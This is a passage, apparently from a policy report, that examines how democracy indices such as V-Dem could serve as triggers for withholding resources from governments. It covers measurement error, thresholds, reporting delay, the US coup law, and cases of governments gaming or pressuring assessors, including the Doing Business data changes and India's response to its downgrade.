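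Part of the explanation is that the organisations measure different things. Two of the three indices in V-Dem's liberal component measure checks on the executive, and many of the US losses occurred there. Freedom House covers a broad range of political rights and civil liberties. The EIU gives political participation and political culture a fifth of its weight each. A president who sidelines the legislature does not directly lower either of these, and may raise participation if opponents protest.

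V-Dem also calculates its scores differently from Freedom House and the EIU. Freedom House awards up to four points on each of 25 questions and adds them up, so a three-point fall could mean one point less on three questions. The EIU averages its five categories. In both systems, a severe loss in one area doesn't affect the points from other areas. V-Dem's formula multiplies its two parts, so a loss in one also reduces how much the other contributes to the index. By the rough estimates above, the two parts of the US score fell by an average of about 0.125, but the index fell by 0.18.

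V-Dem's score is also more sensitive to small changes of opinion. If two of five experts lower their answer by one step, the model's estimate can fall by part of a step. On a scale of whole points, scorers must either take a point off or leave the score unchanged. The record before 2025 fits this explanation. Between 2020 and 2023, V-Dem's score for the US rose from 0.73 to 0.79, while Freedom House's stayed at 83 and the EIU's fell slightly.

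The Polity Project, which rates countries from −10 to +10, reached a harsher conclusion much sooner. It gave the United States a 10 in 2015 but only a 5 in 2020, too low to count as a democracy. In a January 2025 update, it described the country as on the verge of autocracy. Respected assessors therefore called the United States free, flawed, newly downgraded or no longer democratic in the same year, so the choice of assessor can matter more than the choice of threshold.

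### Are the experts becoming more pessimistic?

The main challenge to scores of this kind is *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng. They looked at indicators that require little judgment, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade, whereas expert ratings did show one. One possible explanation they consider is that the experts have become more pessimistic. Experts who keep reading that democracy is in retreat may judge the same conduct more harshly than they would have in 2010. Little and Meng accept that leaders could instead be damaging democracy in ways that only judgment can detect, but they think the existing evidence does not establish this.

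V-Dem's model offers limited protection against such a shift. It estimates how strict each expert is compared with the others, but Pemstein and colleagues' equations keep each expert's cut-offs the same from year to year. If all the experts became stricter together, the model would record the change as a decline in democracy, and the credibility intervals would not reflect the error. In its methodology, V-Dem treats error that changes over time as a serious question and refers users to a 2024 analysis by Tetteh and Edgell.

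V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied to Little and Meng in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They dispute that expert bias explains the decline and question how much of democracy the "objective" measures can capture.

Hungary's lower retirement age for judges was a matter of public record, but it took judgment to recognise it as a way to capture the courts. Statistics on how often governments lose elections would not have reflected it. American executive orders are also easy to count, and President Donald Trump signed more of them early in his second term than in the whole of his first, but it takes judgment to tell which ones exceeded his powers.

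Yet the Hungarian election of April 2026 also gives Little and Meng some support. V-Dem classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, and less than four months later the opposition won overwhelmingly. The result suggests that incumbents' election losses carry information that expert ratings can miss. It does not refute the label, because the opposition can win an unfair election in an electoral autocracy.

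The two sides disagree less than some headlines imply. According to V-Dem's release statement for 2025, most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. If every country counts equally, the world average on the Liberal Democracy Index has fallen by 10 percent from its 2012 peak, back to its 1995 level. The more dramatic claim, that democracy has returned to its 1978 level, comes from weighting countries by population, so that India counts for far more than Denmark. Nord and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that democracy is about people. They also cite a 2026 article in which Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, finds the present wave of decline worse than that of the 1930s. Because the article uses V-Dem data, it cannot show whether the experts' standards have changed.

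For a rule about a single country, a sudden shift among the experts on that country is a more serious worry than a slow worldwide drift. Such a shift could explain why the US score fell by 0.18 in one year while most countries' scores barely moved, which a worldwide drift could not. Pew Research Center notes that some academics have criticised democracy ratings and others have defended them, and critics could raise several points about the US score for 2025.

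Nord and colleagues find that only six countries have had larger one-year falls than the United States since 2000. Five had military coups, and in the sixth, Tunisia, the president seized power. The United States still had a functioning opposition and courts that heard cases against the government, which is one reason to doubt that its fall belongs on that list. V-Dem's defenders can answer that the list compares changes in score rather than levels. A country that starts at 0.75 has much further to fall than one that starts at 0.3, and at 0.57 the United States still scored far above most countries after a coup.

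Most of V-Dem's experts are academics, and universities were among the institutions in conflict with the administration in 2025. Experts who feel threatened may rate a government more harshly on every question, and if they all follow the same news, they may do so together. Nobody outside V-Dem can check the experts' backgrounds because it keeps their identities secret. It has good reasons to do so, since taking part is dangerous in some countries and governments that know their ratings affect their standing abroad have a motive to pressure the experts.

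The US ratings offer some evidence against general hostility among the experts. They could have marked down freedom of association, which they mostly rate every year, but those ratings changed far less than the ones for executive oversight and the media. The election ratings are not evidence either way, because V-Dem did not ask for new ones. Three organisations with different methods all lowered their scores, and the V-Dem losses are concentrated in specific areas, so checks on the US president probably did weaken sharply in 2025. The exact figure of 0.18 is much less certain.

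V-Dem could test whether experts' standards are shifting by giving them the same anchoring vignettes every few years. The vignettes describe invented countries that stay the same, so any change in the answers would have to come from the experts. V-Dem could also compare how experts living in the United States and experts living elsewhere rated the country in 2025. It already publishes each expert's ratings without names, so outsiders can at least check whether the fall came from a few experts or from nearly all of them.

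### Who runs V-Dem, and why old scores change

Five professors at universities in Sweden, Norway and the United States form V-Dem's highest decision-making body. *V-Dem Organization and Management v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) lists them as Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen, Staffan Lindberg and Jan Teorell. Steven Wilson succeeded Lindberg as head of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg in February 2026. The annual Democracy Report, which attracts most of the publicity, carries a disclaimer that its views are its authors' own and not an official position of the project.

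Much of V-Dem's money comes from Swedish public institutions. The Swedish Research Council funds Demscore, a group of Swedish research databases that pays for part of V-Dem's work, and the University of Gothenburg has contributed substantially from the start. Pemstein and colleagues also thank the US National Science Foundation and two Swedish foundations for supporting the measurement model. V-Dem says on its *Funders* page that it works only with funders that respect its independence. This policy does more to protect its results from interference than to keep the project funded. The Polity Project has lacked consistent funding in recent years and no longer publishes annual updates, so a rule tied to its scores would now have no new scores to use.

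V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset with each annual release, so a country's score for a past year, such as 2015, may change. Experts join and leave, and those who stay may correct earlier answers if they find better information. Because the model estimates every expert's strictness from all the ratings on a question, new answers about one country can slightly alter the scores of another.

For this reason V-Dem warns users not to compare absolute scores from different releases. The US scores of 0.75 and 0.57 can be compared to show a fall because both come from version 16. Subtracting the 2025 score in version 16 from the 2024 score in version 15 would mix a change in the country with a change in the data. V-Dem keeps older versions available, so a contract or treaty could name the release it relies on, but it would then keep any errors that V-Dem later corrected.

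A rule's drafters would also need to settle what period a yearly V-Dem score covers. The release statement describes the 2025 scores as showing the situation on 31 December, but according to V-Dem's codebook for the previous version, yearly index scores are an average over all the days of the year. If experts date a takeover to late November, it would count in full in a score for 31 December but would barely lower an average for the year.

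## Choosing a threshold and coping with delay

A rule that uses V-Dem's index needs a threshold, which is the score, or the fall in score, at which the supplier stops supplying. The 2025 US scores are a useful test because reasonable thresholds lead to opposite decisions. The table applies five kinds of rule to those scores, using example settings. The three assessors in the last two rows are V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit.

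| Rule | Example setting | Do the 2025 US scores trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | Index below 0.60 | Yes, at 0.57 |
| Fixed level | Index below 0.50 | No |
| Fall within one year | More than 0.10 | Yes, at 0.18 |
| Change of category | Liberal to electoral democracy | Yes |
| Change of category | Democracy to autocracy | No |
| Whole credibility interval below a level | Top of the 68 percent interval below 0.60 | No, the top is 0.62 |
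| Two of three assessors agree | Two lower the country's category | No, only V-Dem did |
| Two of three assessors agree | Two record any fall at all | Yes, all three did |

### The chance that a country is really below the line

A fixed level is the easiest rule to explain, and a government cannot escape it by declining slowly. But the published score is an estimate. V-Dem's 68 percent credibility interval for the United States runs from 0.51 to 0.62. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 68 percent of the probability lies within one standard error of the centre. Half the interval's width, 0.055, can therefore serve as the standard error. The chance that the true score lies below a level T is then:

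P(true score < T) = Φ((T − 0.57) / 0.055)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two example levels give:

- for 0.60: Φ(0.03 / 0.055) = Φ(0.55), or about 71 percent
- for 0.50: Φ(−0.07 / 0.055) = Φ(−1.27), or about 10 percent

The normal curve is only an approximation, since the index runs only from 0 to 1 and the real interval is slightly lopsided. The error is small near the middle of the scale.

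Whether 71 percent is enough depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If p is the chance that the country is below the level, withholding is the better choice when p times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. With the level at 0.60, that holds if a miss is at least 0.41 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 0.50, a miss would have to be nine times as harmful.

A fixed threshold also excludes most countries. In the 2025 scores that Nord and colleagues list, 134 of 179 countries are below 0.60, including Greece, Croatia, Slovenia and Slovakia, and at least 112 are below 0.50. Many of them have never scored above the threshold, so the rule treats a government that is dismantling a democracy the same as one in a country that was never very democratic.

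Requiring the whole interval to lie below the threshold gives the government the benefit of the doubt. With a threshold of 0.60, a country measured as precisely as the United States would have to score below 0.545 to meet this test with the 68 percent interval, and below about 0.49 with a 95 percent interval. The 95 percent test is so demanding that a country whose true score had fallen to 0.50 would avoid triggering it more often than not. The rule is also more lenient towards countries that experts disagree about, because their intervals are wider.

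A change of category is easy to announce, but the boundaries between categories have the same problem. Zambia moved from democracy to autocracy in 2025, but Nord and colleagues mark it as possibly still a democracy. They place 21 countries in the uncertain zone around that boundary alone. In a commentary printed with their report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between categories arbitrary.

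Requiring two of three assessors to agree reduces false alarms, provided the assessors make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a collapse, independently of the others. The chance that at least two do so is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. The effect on missed collapses depends on how often each assessor recognises a real one. If each has a 70 percent chance, at least two will recognise it 78 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, that falls to 35 percent, and the supplier would detect more collapses by relying on a single assessor.

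In practice, experts who follow the same news will share some mistakes, so the gain is smaller than this. The drafters would also have to define what counts as agreement, since only V-Dem recorded a large fall for the US in 2025.

### False alarms and misses in V-Dem's record

V-Dem's record contains 36 one-year falls larger than the US fall of 2025 (Nord and colleagues count 35), or about one every four years across 179 countries. The rate since 2000 is similar, with six falls: Fiji in 2000, Thailand in 2006 and 2014, Myanmar in 2021, and Burkina Faso and Tunisia in 2022. Each of these six followed a seizure of power, so a threshold of 0.18 would have produced no obvious false alarm among them.

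A lower threshold would give the supplier more cases to review. The US score on the Electoral Democracy Index fell by 0.10 in 2025, and V-Dem has recorded 163 larger falls on that index. That is slightly more than one a year worldwide, so a committee could still review each case individually.

Random error seems to cause fewer false alarms than the intervals suggest. If the errors in successive years were independent, each with a standard error of 0.055, the standard error of the change would be 0.055 × √2, or 0.078. A stable country would then appear to fall by more than 0.10 about one year in ten. Around 70 countries had standard errors between 0.05 and 0.063 in 2025, so about seven of them should have shown such a fall by chance. Only the United States did, and the next-largest fall was about a third as large. The errors must largely persist from year to year, so they cancel out when the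 scores are subtracted. Even if the errors were independent, the chance that the true US fall exceeded 0.10 would be about 85 percent.

Misses are a more serious problem for a one-year rule. A country with a low score cannot fall far, and 66 countries scored 0.18 or less in 2025. Neither Egypt's 2013 coup nor Niger's 2023 coup appears among the six larger falls. The rule can also be late. Tunisia's president seized power in 2021, but the big fall in the country's score came in 2022.

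It would also have missed several of this century's best-known declines. The table uses Nord and colleagues' figures, and each starting year is the last year before the decline began.

| Country | Starting score | Score in 2025 | Total fall | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.77 in 2009 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.028 |
| Serbia | 0.52 in 2009 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.020 |
| India | 0.57 in 2008 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.018 |
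| Mexico | 0.43 in 2019 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.035 |
| United States | 0.79 in 2023 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.109 |

Hungary's score fell twice as far as that of the United States, but never by enough in one year to reach a threshold of 0.18. Nord and colleagues find that Viktor Orbán took more than four years to bring about a decline as large as the US one, an average of about 0.05 a year. A threshold of 0.10 would probably have missed Hungary as well, unless much of the decline came in a single year.

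A fixed threshold would have responded late to Hungary's decline. After four years, at the end of 2013, the country's score was still above 0.55, even though, by Scheppele's account, the government had captured the constitutional court within three years. A rule that applied only once the country became an autocracy would not have taken effect until 2018.

Adding up small falls is a better way to detect slow declines. Nord and colleagues do this with the Electoral Democracy Index. They start counting when a country's score falls by more than 0.01 in a year, and classify the country as autocratising once the falls total more than 0.1. This method identifies all five countries in the table, but also 39 others, including Italy and the United Kingdom. A supplier that used it as a trigger would cut off all 44, a quarter of the world's countries.

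The method can also be slow. Cambodia joined the list only in the 2026 edition, although Nord and colleagues date the start of its decline to 2015. V-Dem's principal investigators object that the start and end points of these episodes of decline are in many respects arbitrary.

A drafter could instead measure the total fall over a fixed period. With a threshold of 0.20 over five years, Hungary would probably have triggered the rule in about 2014. At their average pace, Serbia and India would have lost only about 0.10 and 0.09 in five years, so the rule would need a longer period or a smaller threshold to cover them.

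### What a sharp pass mark did to MCC's candidates

MCC's old corruption hurdle applied a sharp threshold to imprecise data by requiring a country to score above the median of its income group. *Hating on the Hurdle* (Dunning, Karver and Kenny 2014) examined 12 low-income countries close to the median in fiscal 2013. Six passed and six failed, but every country's 90 percent confidence interval included the median and the scores of the other 11.

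Of the 75 countries in the low-income group of fiscal 2004, 18 had crossed the median by fiscal 2012, nine in each direction. None of the 18 was below the median with 90 percent confidence in one year and above it with the same confidence in the other. Among 30 lower-middle-income countries, ten crossed the median and only Georgia met that standard. Most of the apparent successes and failures could have been measurement error.

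Dunning and colleagues count 85 cases between fiscal 2004 and fiscal 2014, involving 28 countries, in which a country met every other requirement and failed only on corruption. In fiscal 2014, Benin and Sierra Leone lost their eligibility while they were preparing compacts. Kenny (2014) notes in *Hating on the MCC's Corruption Hard Hurdle* that Benin scored exactly at the median and Sierra Leone just below it. He compares the hurdle to an employer who gives a worker a watch that may be ten minutes wrong, then fires the worker for arriving a minute late.

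The Center for Global Development's *MCC Has a Corruption Problem* (2017) reports MCC admitted that neither country's policies had deteriorated. It also finds that about half of all candidate countries had scores statistically indistinguishable from the median. It defends the sharp cutoff for a country's first selection because the rule is transparent, even though luck decides many of the middling cases. But it objects to using the same cutoff to end an existing partnership.

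That distinction seems right. A funder with too few grants for every deserving country must turn some away, whereas cutting off an existing partner implies that its government has done something wrong. The center proposes letting a partner pass as long as its score is within the margin of error of its score when MCC first chose it. Because this compares each new score with the same starting year, a series of small declines would eventually exceed the margin.

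The center opposes cutting a partner off after three failures in a row, because MCC would then have a reason to rush an unfinished compact to signature after the second failure. It also opposes letting a country fail during preparation but requiring a pass at the end, because a random change in the data could still waste years of work.

A margin of error can also be too small. Center for Global Development's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down the MCC Corruption Hard Hurdle* (2014) points out that the published margins leave out errors that the underlying sources share. Dunning and colleagues cite a comparison in eight African countries where corruption specialists predicted the results of a household survey. On average, they expected 52 percent of people to report having been victims of corruption, but 13 percent did. If the experts all overestimate corruption, their agreement makes the estimate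 look more precise than it is.

Peru illustrates both shared error and delay. In 2000, tapes emerged showing its intelligence chief bribing legislators, judges and television executives. The country's corruption score had improved between 1998 and 2000, while the bribery was going on, and fell sharply only after the tapes came out.

### How long a finding takes

If a government seized power in early January 2025, the seizure would first affect the V-Dem scores published in March 2026, about 14 months later. A seizure in late December would appear within three months. For events spread evenly through the year, the average wait is between eight and nine months. Waiting for a second annual score to confirm the first adds another year.

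V-Dem updates most of its election ratings only in election years, so the wait for them is longer. If a US administration had begun to undermine the running of elections in January 2025, those ratings would not reflect it until V-Dem published its scores for 2026, more than two years later.

The table compares this with other kinds of finding.

| Finding | Delay |
|---|---|
| V-Dem's annual scores | Under 3 months to about 14 months after the event |
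| Corruption scores on MCC's scorecard | Two to four years after the original surveys |
| EU suspension of Hungary's funds | 232 days after formal notification |
| US finding of a coup in Burkina Faso, January 2022 | 26 days after the coup began |
| US finding of a coup in Niger, July 2023 | 76 days after the coup began |
| US finding of a coup in Egypt, 2013 | Never made |

A 14-month delay may be tolerable when a government needs three years to capture a court, but it is far too long after a coup, because the new rulers could use whatever the supplier provides for a year.

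More frequent expert surveys would shorten the wait. If an assessor surveyed experts every three months and published the results a month later, an event would appear in the results within about four months. But more surveys also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each survey has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8 percent. Experts may also react more strongly to events from the past few weeks than they would at the end of the year.

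Limiting quarterly surveys to countries already in decline would save money but could miss large falls elsewhere. Nord and colleagues publish a watchlist of countries at least three-quarters of the way to their threshold for autocratisation. The United States was not on the 2025 watchlist, so surveys limited to those countries would have missed the largest fall of the year. Quarterly surveys would be more useful if they covered every country that receives the resource and led only to a temporary pause, which would lapse unless the annual score confirmed the decline.

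### The US law on coups

A trigger can also be an event instead of a score, as in the US ban on aid after military coups. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) explains the current provision, Section 7008, whose origins date to the 1980s. The ban covers military coups and other coups in which the military played a decisive role. Full aid can resume only after the Secretary of State certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office.

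The coup restriction is close to automatic on paper. *Impacts of Section 7008, the 'Coup Restriction', on U.S. Policy in Niger* (Harrison 2023) explains that it depends on the facts, whatever officials call the event in public. But the law does not define the "duly elected" leader whose removal counts, and it sets no deadline for officials to make a finding, so an administration that wants to keep paying can avoid making one.

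This happened with Egypt in 2013, and Congress then accepted the outcome. Starting in fiscal 2014, it passed spending laws that allowed conditional aid to Egypt despite the coup provision.

Four weeks after soldiers took over Niger in July 2023, the US administration was still avoiding the word "coup". Niger hosted about 1,100 US troops, and the United States had spent more than $100 million on a base there. Harrison thinks officials mainly wanted to leave room for a negotiated return to civilian rule, because a formal finding of a coup would have blocked full aid until a new elected government took office.

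A short delay of this kind can be defended, because a country should not lose years of aid over a coup that fails within weeks. The United States had also suspended military cooperation and paused some aid programmes in Niger well before its formal finding in October, so the new rulers gained less from the delay than its 76 days might suggest.

Officials have also avoided applying the law in other ways. After soldiers forced out the president of Honduras in 2009, the State Department called it a coup but not a "military coup", partly because the legislature and courts had endorsed it. When Niger's army removed an earlier president in 2010, the department noted that he had extended his own rule, suggesting he was no longer duly elected. Officials suspended aid in both cases, according to the Congressional Research Service, but avoiding the law left them free to restart some programmes when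 they chose. In Burkina Faso in 2014, they described the president's removal as a popular uprising.

In December 2022 Congress allowed the Secretary of State to exempt individual programmes from the law on national security grounds, partly in the hope that officials would then identify coups more openly. Harrison saw no such change in the first weeks after Niger's coup. The administration eventually applied the law to both Niger and Gabon, which had a coup the same year, and in 2024 it used the exemption for the first time, to continue maritime security aid to Gabon. Two cases are too few to show that the power to exempt programmes led the administration to apply the law.

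The Congressional Research Service asks whether Congress should set a deadline or give independent third parties a role. A rule could do both by stopping aid 30 days after a named outside body reports that soldiers have removed an elected leader, unless the Secretary of State certifies in writing that they have not. Officials would then have to take a public position to continue the aid. *H.R. 8595*, a House spending bill in the 2025–2026 Congress, repeats the existing ban in the same words.

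Even a strict version would miss leaders who stay in office and remove the checks on their own power. The law would not have applied to Orbán, or to Tunisia's president in 2021, because nobody had deposed an elected head of government. Drafters could add other clearly dated events, such as cancelling a national election or closing the legislature, but a government that removes those checks through ordinary legislation may never do any of these things.

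### Matching the rule to the purpose

A supplier can use several of these rules at once, attaching mild consequences to the fast, less reliable ones and severe consequences to the slower, more reliable ones.

| Purpose | Suitable rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing new recipients | Fixed level | Luck decides cases near the line |
| Cutting off an existing recipient | Whole interval below a level | Misses many countries that are truly below it |
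| Detecting a sudden collapse | Large fall within one year | Up to 14 months late, and insensitive where scores are already low |
| Detecting slow decline | Total fall since a fixed starting year | The choice of year and size is partly arbitrary |
| Imposing a severe or lasting penalty | Two of three assessors record a large fall | More misses if the assessors are insensitive |
| Responding to a military coup | Event trigger with a deadline and an outside finding | Does not cover lawful takeovers |
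| Pausing supply while waiting for better evidence | Quarterly expert survey | More false alarms |
| Prompting a public review | Change of category | Small changes can move a country across a boundary |

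## How governments game the scores and conditions

A threshold is useful only if the score still measures democracy once something valuable depends on it. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to push it up or down. If a ministry funds schools based on test results, for example, teachers will drill pupils for the test, and the results may rise even though pupils have learned little more.

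Governments have more ways to game a score than teachers do. They can limit their reforms to what the assessor measures, press the assessor for a better result, or get someone to alter the data. They can also sponsor friendlier assessors and attack the reputation or funding of critical ones. Sometimes they don't need to change the score, because they can bargain with the supplier, as Orbán did with his veto, or because a funder loosens its rules, as MCC did on corruption.

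### Changing only what is measured

The fullest evidence comes from the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries on business regulation from 2006 until its last edition in October 2019, when it covered 190 countries. Countries ranked higher if their laws made it quicker and cheaper to run a company, and heads of government set public targets for their rank. Russia, for example, aimed to climb from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

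*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) reports that more than 50 countries had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and they rose 11 places while the others fell 13. They gained about 1.03 places for each reform, compared with 0.55 for countries without a committee. The committees probably chose the reforms that would raise their country's rank most, although a government keen enough to form a committee may also be better at carrying out reforms.

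The ranking itself seems to have had a modest effect. Doshi and colleagues looked at the procedures, days, cost and minimum capital that countries required to start a business. All four were already improving before 2006 and improved more afterward. After allowing for the earlier trend, the researchers found a clear break only in procedures and cost.

Governments said they wanted a better rank to attract investors, so Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. Everyone read the same economic facts about an unnamed country. Some were also told that it ranked 30th, some that it ranked 130th, and some were given no rank. Those told 30th were more willing to recommend investing than those told 130th, by just over one point on a seven-point scale. Those given no rank answered much like those told 30th. In this experiment, a bad rank deterred investors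 more than a good rank attracted them, which would give governments near the bottom the strongest reason to game the ranking.

Doshi and colleagues leave open whether the reforms helped businesses. They cite earlier research that found little relation between the Bank's figures, which described formal rules, and firms' experiences as reported in surveys. Firms in some countries with low ranks for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries with higher ranks.

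India rose from 142nd place in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking in 2014 to 63rd in 2019. openDemocracy's *Inside India's battle to control the democracy narrative* reports that the government used the Bank's method to pick changes that would raise the scores of Delhi and Mumbai, the only Indian cities the Bank assessed. For example, it stopped requiring new companies to obtain an official seal and moved export paperwork online. These changes were real, though small, and firms presumably welcomed them. But a rise of 79 places suggested that doing business had become much easier across the whole country, which evidence from two cities could not establish. A better test would be whether firms in other Indian cities also reported less delay.

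Governments can game election monitoring in the same way. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which sends election observers, condemned Armenia's 2003 elections for extensive fraud in voting and counting. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*, the government next relied on biased media coverage and pressed public employees to campaign for it, and the observers gave the 2007 election a passing grade. Hungary's paper reforms similarly met the wording of a condition while leaving officials most of their control.

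### How the World Bank altered its own ranking

In June 2020, members of the *Doing Business* team told their managers that staff had improperly changed data in two editions of the report. The World Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. The table draws on the firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

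| Country | Edition | What staff changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Three data points | Ranked 78th instead of 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | A legal rights score and the time needed to comply with a new tax | Overtook Jordan to lead the list of most improved countries |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | Tax compliance time, to match the Saudi change | Same rank |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Left out reforms on three topics | Lost nearly two points and its place on the most-improved list |

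Chinese officials had complained since May 2017 that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The Bank was then asking its member countries for more capital, and China's agreement mattered. In October, a draft ranked China 85th. Its score had improved, but countries close to it had improved more, as in the invented MCC example of Sarenia.

Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to recalculate China's result with Hong Kong included, which would have lifted it to 70th. The Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. The team then considered using only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same change in method would have raised other countries too. A few team leaders then looked for questionable data points that they could change without affecting other countries. They changed three, on starting a business, access to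 credit and paying taxes. The changes added nearly a point to China's score and returned it to 78th.

A senior director told the investigators that Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". Georgieva, who had become head of the International Monetary Fund by the time the findings came out, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with their account of her role, in a statement quoted in Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. They also stressed that they were not accusing Chinese officials of misconduct, since many governments complained about their ranks. China may have only needed to complain, because people inside the Bank had their own reasons to keep it happy.

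The Saudi case involved a different conflict of interest. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that the ranking measured, and a better result would show that the advice worked. Jordan was the most improved country in the draft for 2020. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who had become a director at the Bank, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. An employee checked Jordan's data and found them correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead.

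Djankov suspected that Azerbaijan's government had influenced the businesses that supplied the data. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but he still had three left out. He also brought forward a change in scoring after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's result. He defended both decisions on their merits, but several employees thought he was personally hostile to the country. Assessors need some power to reject suspect data, but the Bank had no written rule for doing so, which made it hard to tell whether Djankov was guarding against gaming or abusing that power.

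The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, shows that safeguards against data manipulation were weak. Nine of the 15 team members interviewed reported pressure to manipulate data, and eight of them said they had done so. Over three editions, staff made 112 changes after the draft had circulated within the Bank for comment, and there was no record of senior managers approving any of them. Eleven people could unlock data that the team had already reviewed, and the software did not log it when they did.

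The Bank paused the report in August 2020. That December it published corrections for the four countries and promised a new edition within months (World Bank, 2020), but none appeared. On 16 September 2021 it ended the series, citing the irregularities, the ethical questions they raised and the need for trust in its research (World Bank, 2021). Anyone whose rules relied on the ranking, including MCC, had to find another source.

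### Friendly observers and a compromised assembly

A government that cannot change an assessor's verdict can invite other observers who will give a more favourable one. Researchers call international election observers who are neither willing nor able to report fraud "zombie" or low-quality monitors. *Zombies Ahead* (Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) uses data on 141 observer organisations and finds that low-quality monitors were present at about 23 percent of national elections in 2000 and 39 percent in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed fairly stable.

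International observers gave conflicting accounts of Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of February 2020. The OSCE's 42-page report found that restrictive laws and the political environment prevented genuine competition. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, called the election competitive, open and free in a ten-page report. A third group praised the vote as meeting the OSCE's own standards. A voter who saw only the headlines could reasonably have concluded that the experts disagreed.

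Bush and colleagues find that countries are more likely to host low-quality election monitors if they have closer ties to Russia, the main sponsor of such monitors, or belong to regional organisations made up mostly of authoritarian states. South Africa, a democracy, has also hosted low-quality monitors from its regional organisation, so their presence does not prove that a vote was rigged. A trigger based on observers' verdicts would still be very easy to defeat if it did not name acceptable observers in advance.

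Azerbaijan also found supporters inside an established assessor, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. The Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, reports on human rights and observes elections. In January 2013 it voted down a report on Azerbaijan's political prisoners by Christoph Strässer, a German member. Italian authorities later opened a criminal case against Luca Volontè, an Italian member, on suspicion of accepting more than €2 million from Azerbaijani politicians in return for support, particularly over the Strässer report.

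The Assembly appointed two former judges of the European Court of Human Rights and a former French investigating judge to examine the wider allegations. Their Independent Investigation Body (2018) found a "strong suspicion" that some current and former members had engaged in corrupt activity for Azerbaijan's benefit. It also found that former members had broken the Assembly's code by lobbying. It could not establish that everyone who helped Azerbaijan belonged to one organised scheme, and it considered the gifts to members mostly symbolic.

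The investigators' main criticism of the Assembly as an institution was that it chose the members who wrote its reports and sat on its monitoring committee through procedures with few rules and little transparency. This meant a government could substantially affect its assessment by influencing who was chosen to carry it out. The investigation did not cover the Venice Commission, a separate Council of Europe body whose opinions the EU consults on the rule of law.

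### India's campaign against its downgrade

In March 2021 V-Dem reclassified India as an electoral autocracy, days after Freedom House lowered it from "free" to "partly free". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed such bodies as "self-appointed custodians of the world". Officials had been privately worrying about the rankings for at least a year.

Sanyal and Arora (2022) explain in *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices* that a worse democracy score can make it more expensive for a government to borrow. Both advised the Indian government, though they wrote in their own names. Democracy indices feed into the World Bank's governance indicators, which they estimate carry 18 to 20 percent of the weight in sovereign credit ratings. India was therefore already subject to something like an external trigger, although a gradual and indirect one.

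openDemocracy used internal documents to reconstruct the government's response. In early 2020 it set up a committee of senior officials to track 32 international indices. Diplomats in London offered data to the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), whose economist politely declined and said it never consulted governments on its ratings. Officials also got questions about the EIU's index struck from the agenda of parliament's upper house in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 the government turned to a friendly think tank, the Observer Research Foundation, for an Indian democracy index.

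The attacks on V-Dem focused on its funding, including money from George Soros's foundation. Staffan Lindberg, then V-Dem's director, told openDemocracy that party supporters had led the backlash in Turkey and Hungary, but that the government itself had led it in India. He said two well-known Indian professors left V-Dem's advisory board because ruling-party supporters harassed them, and that one had more or less been forced out of his university. V-Dem's anonymous experts are better protected than these professors, whose names were public, but colleagues who see the harassment may hesitate to become V-Dem experts.

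Some of the Indian criticism is fair, whatever the motives behind the campaign. Sanyal and Arora point out that the EIU uses opinion polls to answer some of its questions, but the international survey it mainly relies on had no Indian results after 2012. The EIU's experts therefore had to answer those questions for India themselves.

They also argue, less convincingly, that V-Dem's experts should be distrusted because India kept its high scores on factual matters, such as the right to vote, while the scores that depend on expert judgment fell after 2014. But Babones, himself a critic of V-Dem and a prominent defender of Indian democracy, notes in *Inside the V-Dem Rankings* that V-Dem gives Belarus a perfect score for elected officials, an item it rates from constitutions. His example shows that a purely factual index would flatter a dictatorship with a good constitution.

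The campaign does not appear to have moved V-Dem. Its 2025 report still classed India as an electoral autocracy, according to The Wire (2025).

### Cutting off the money

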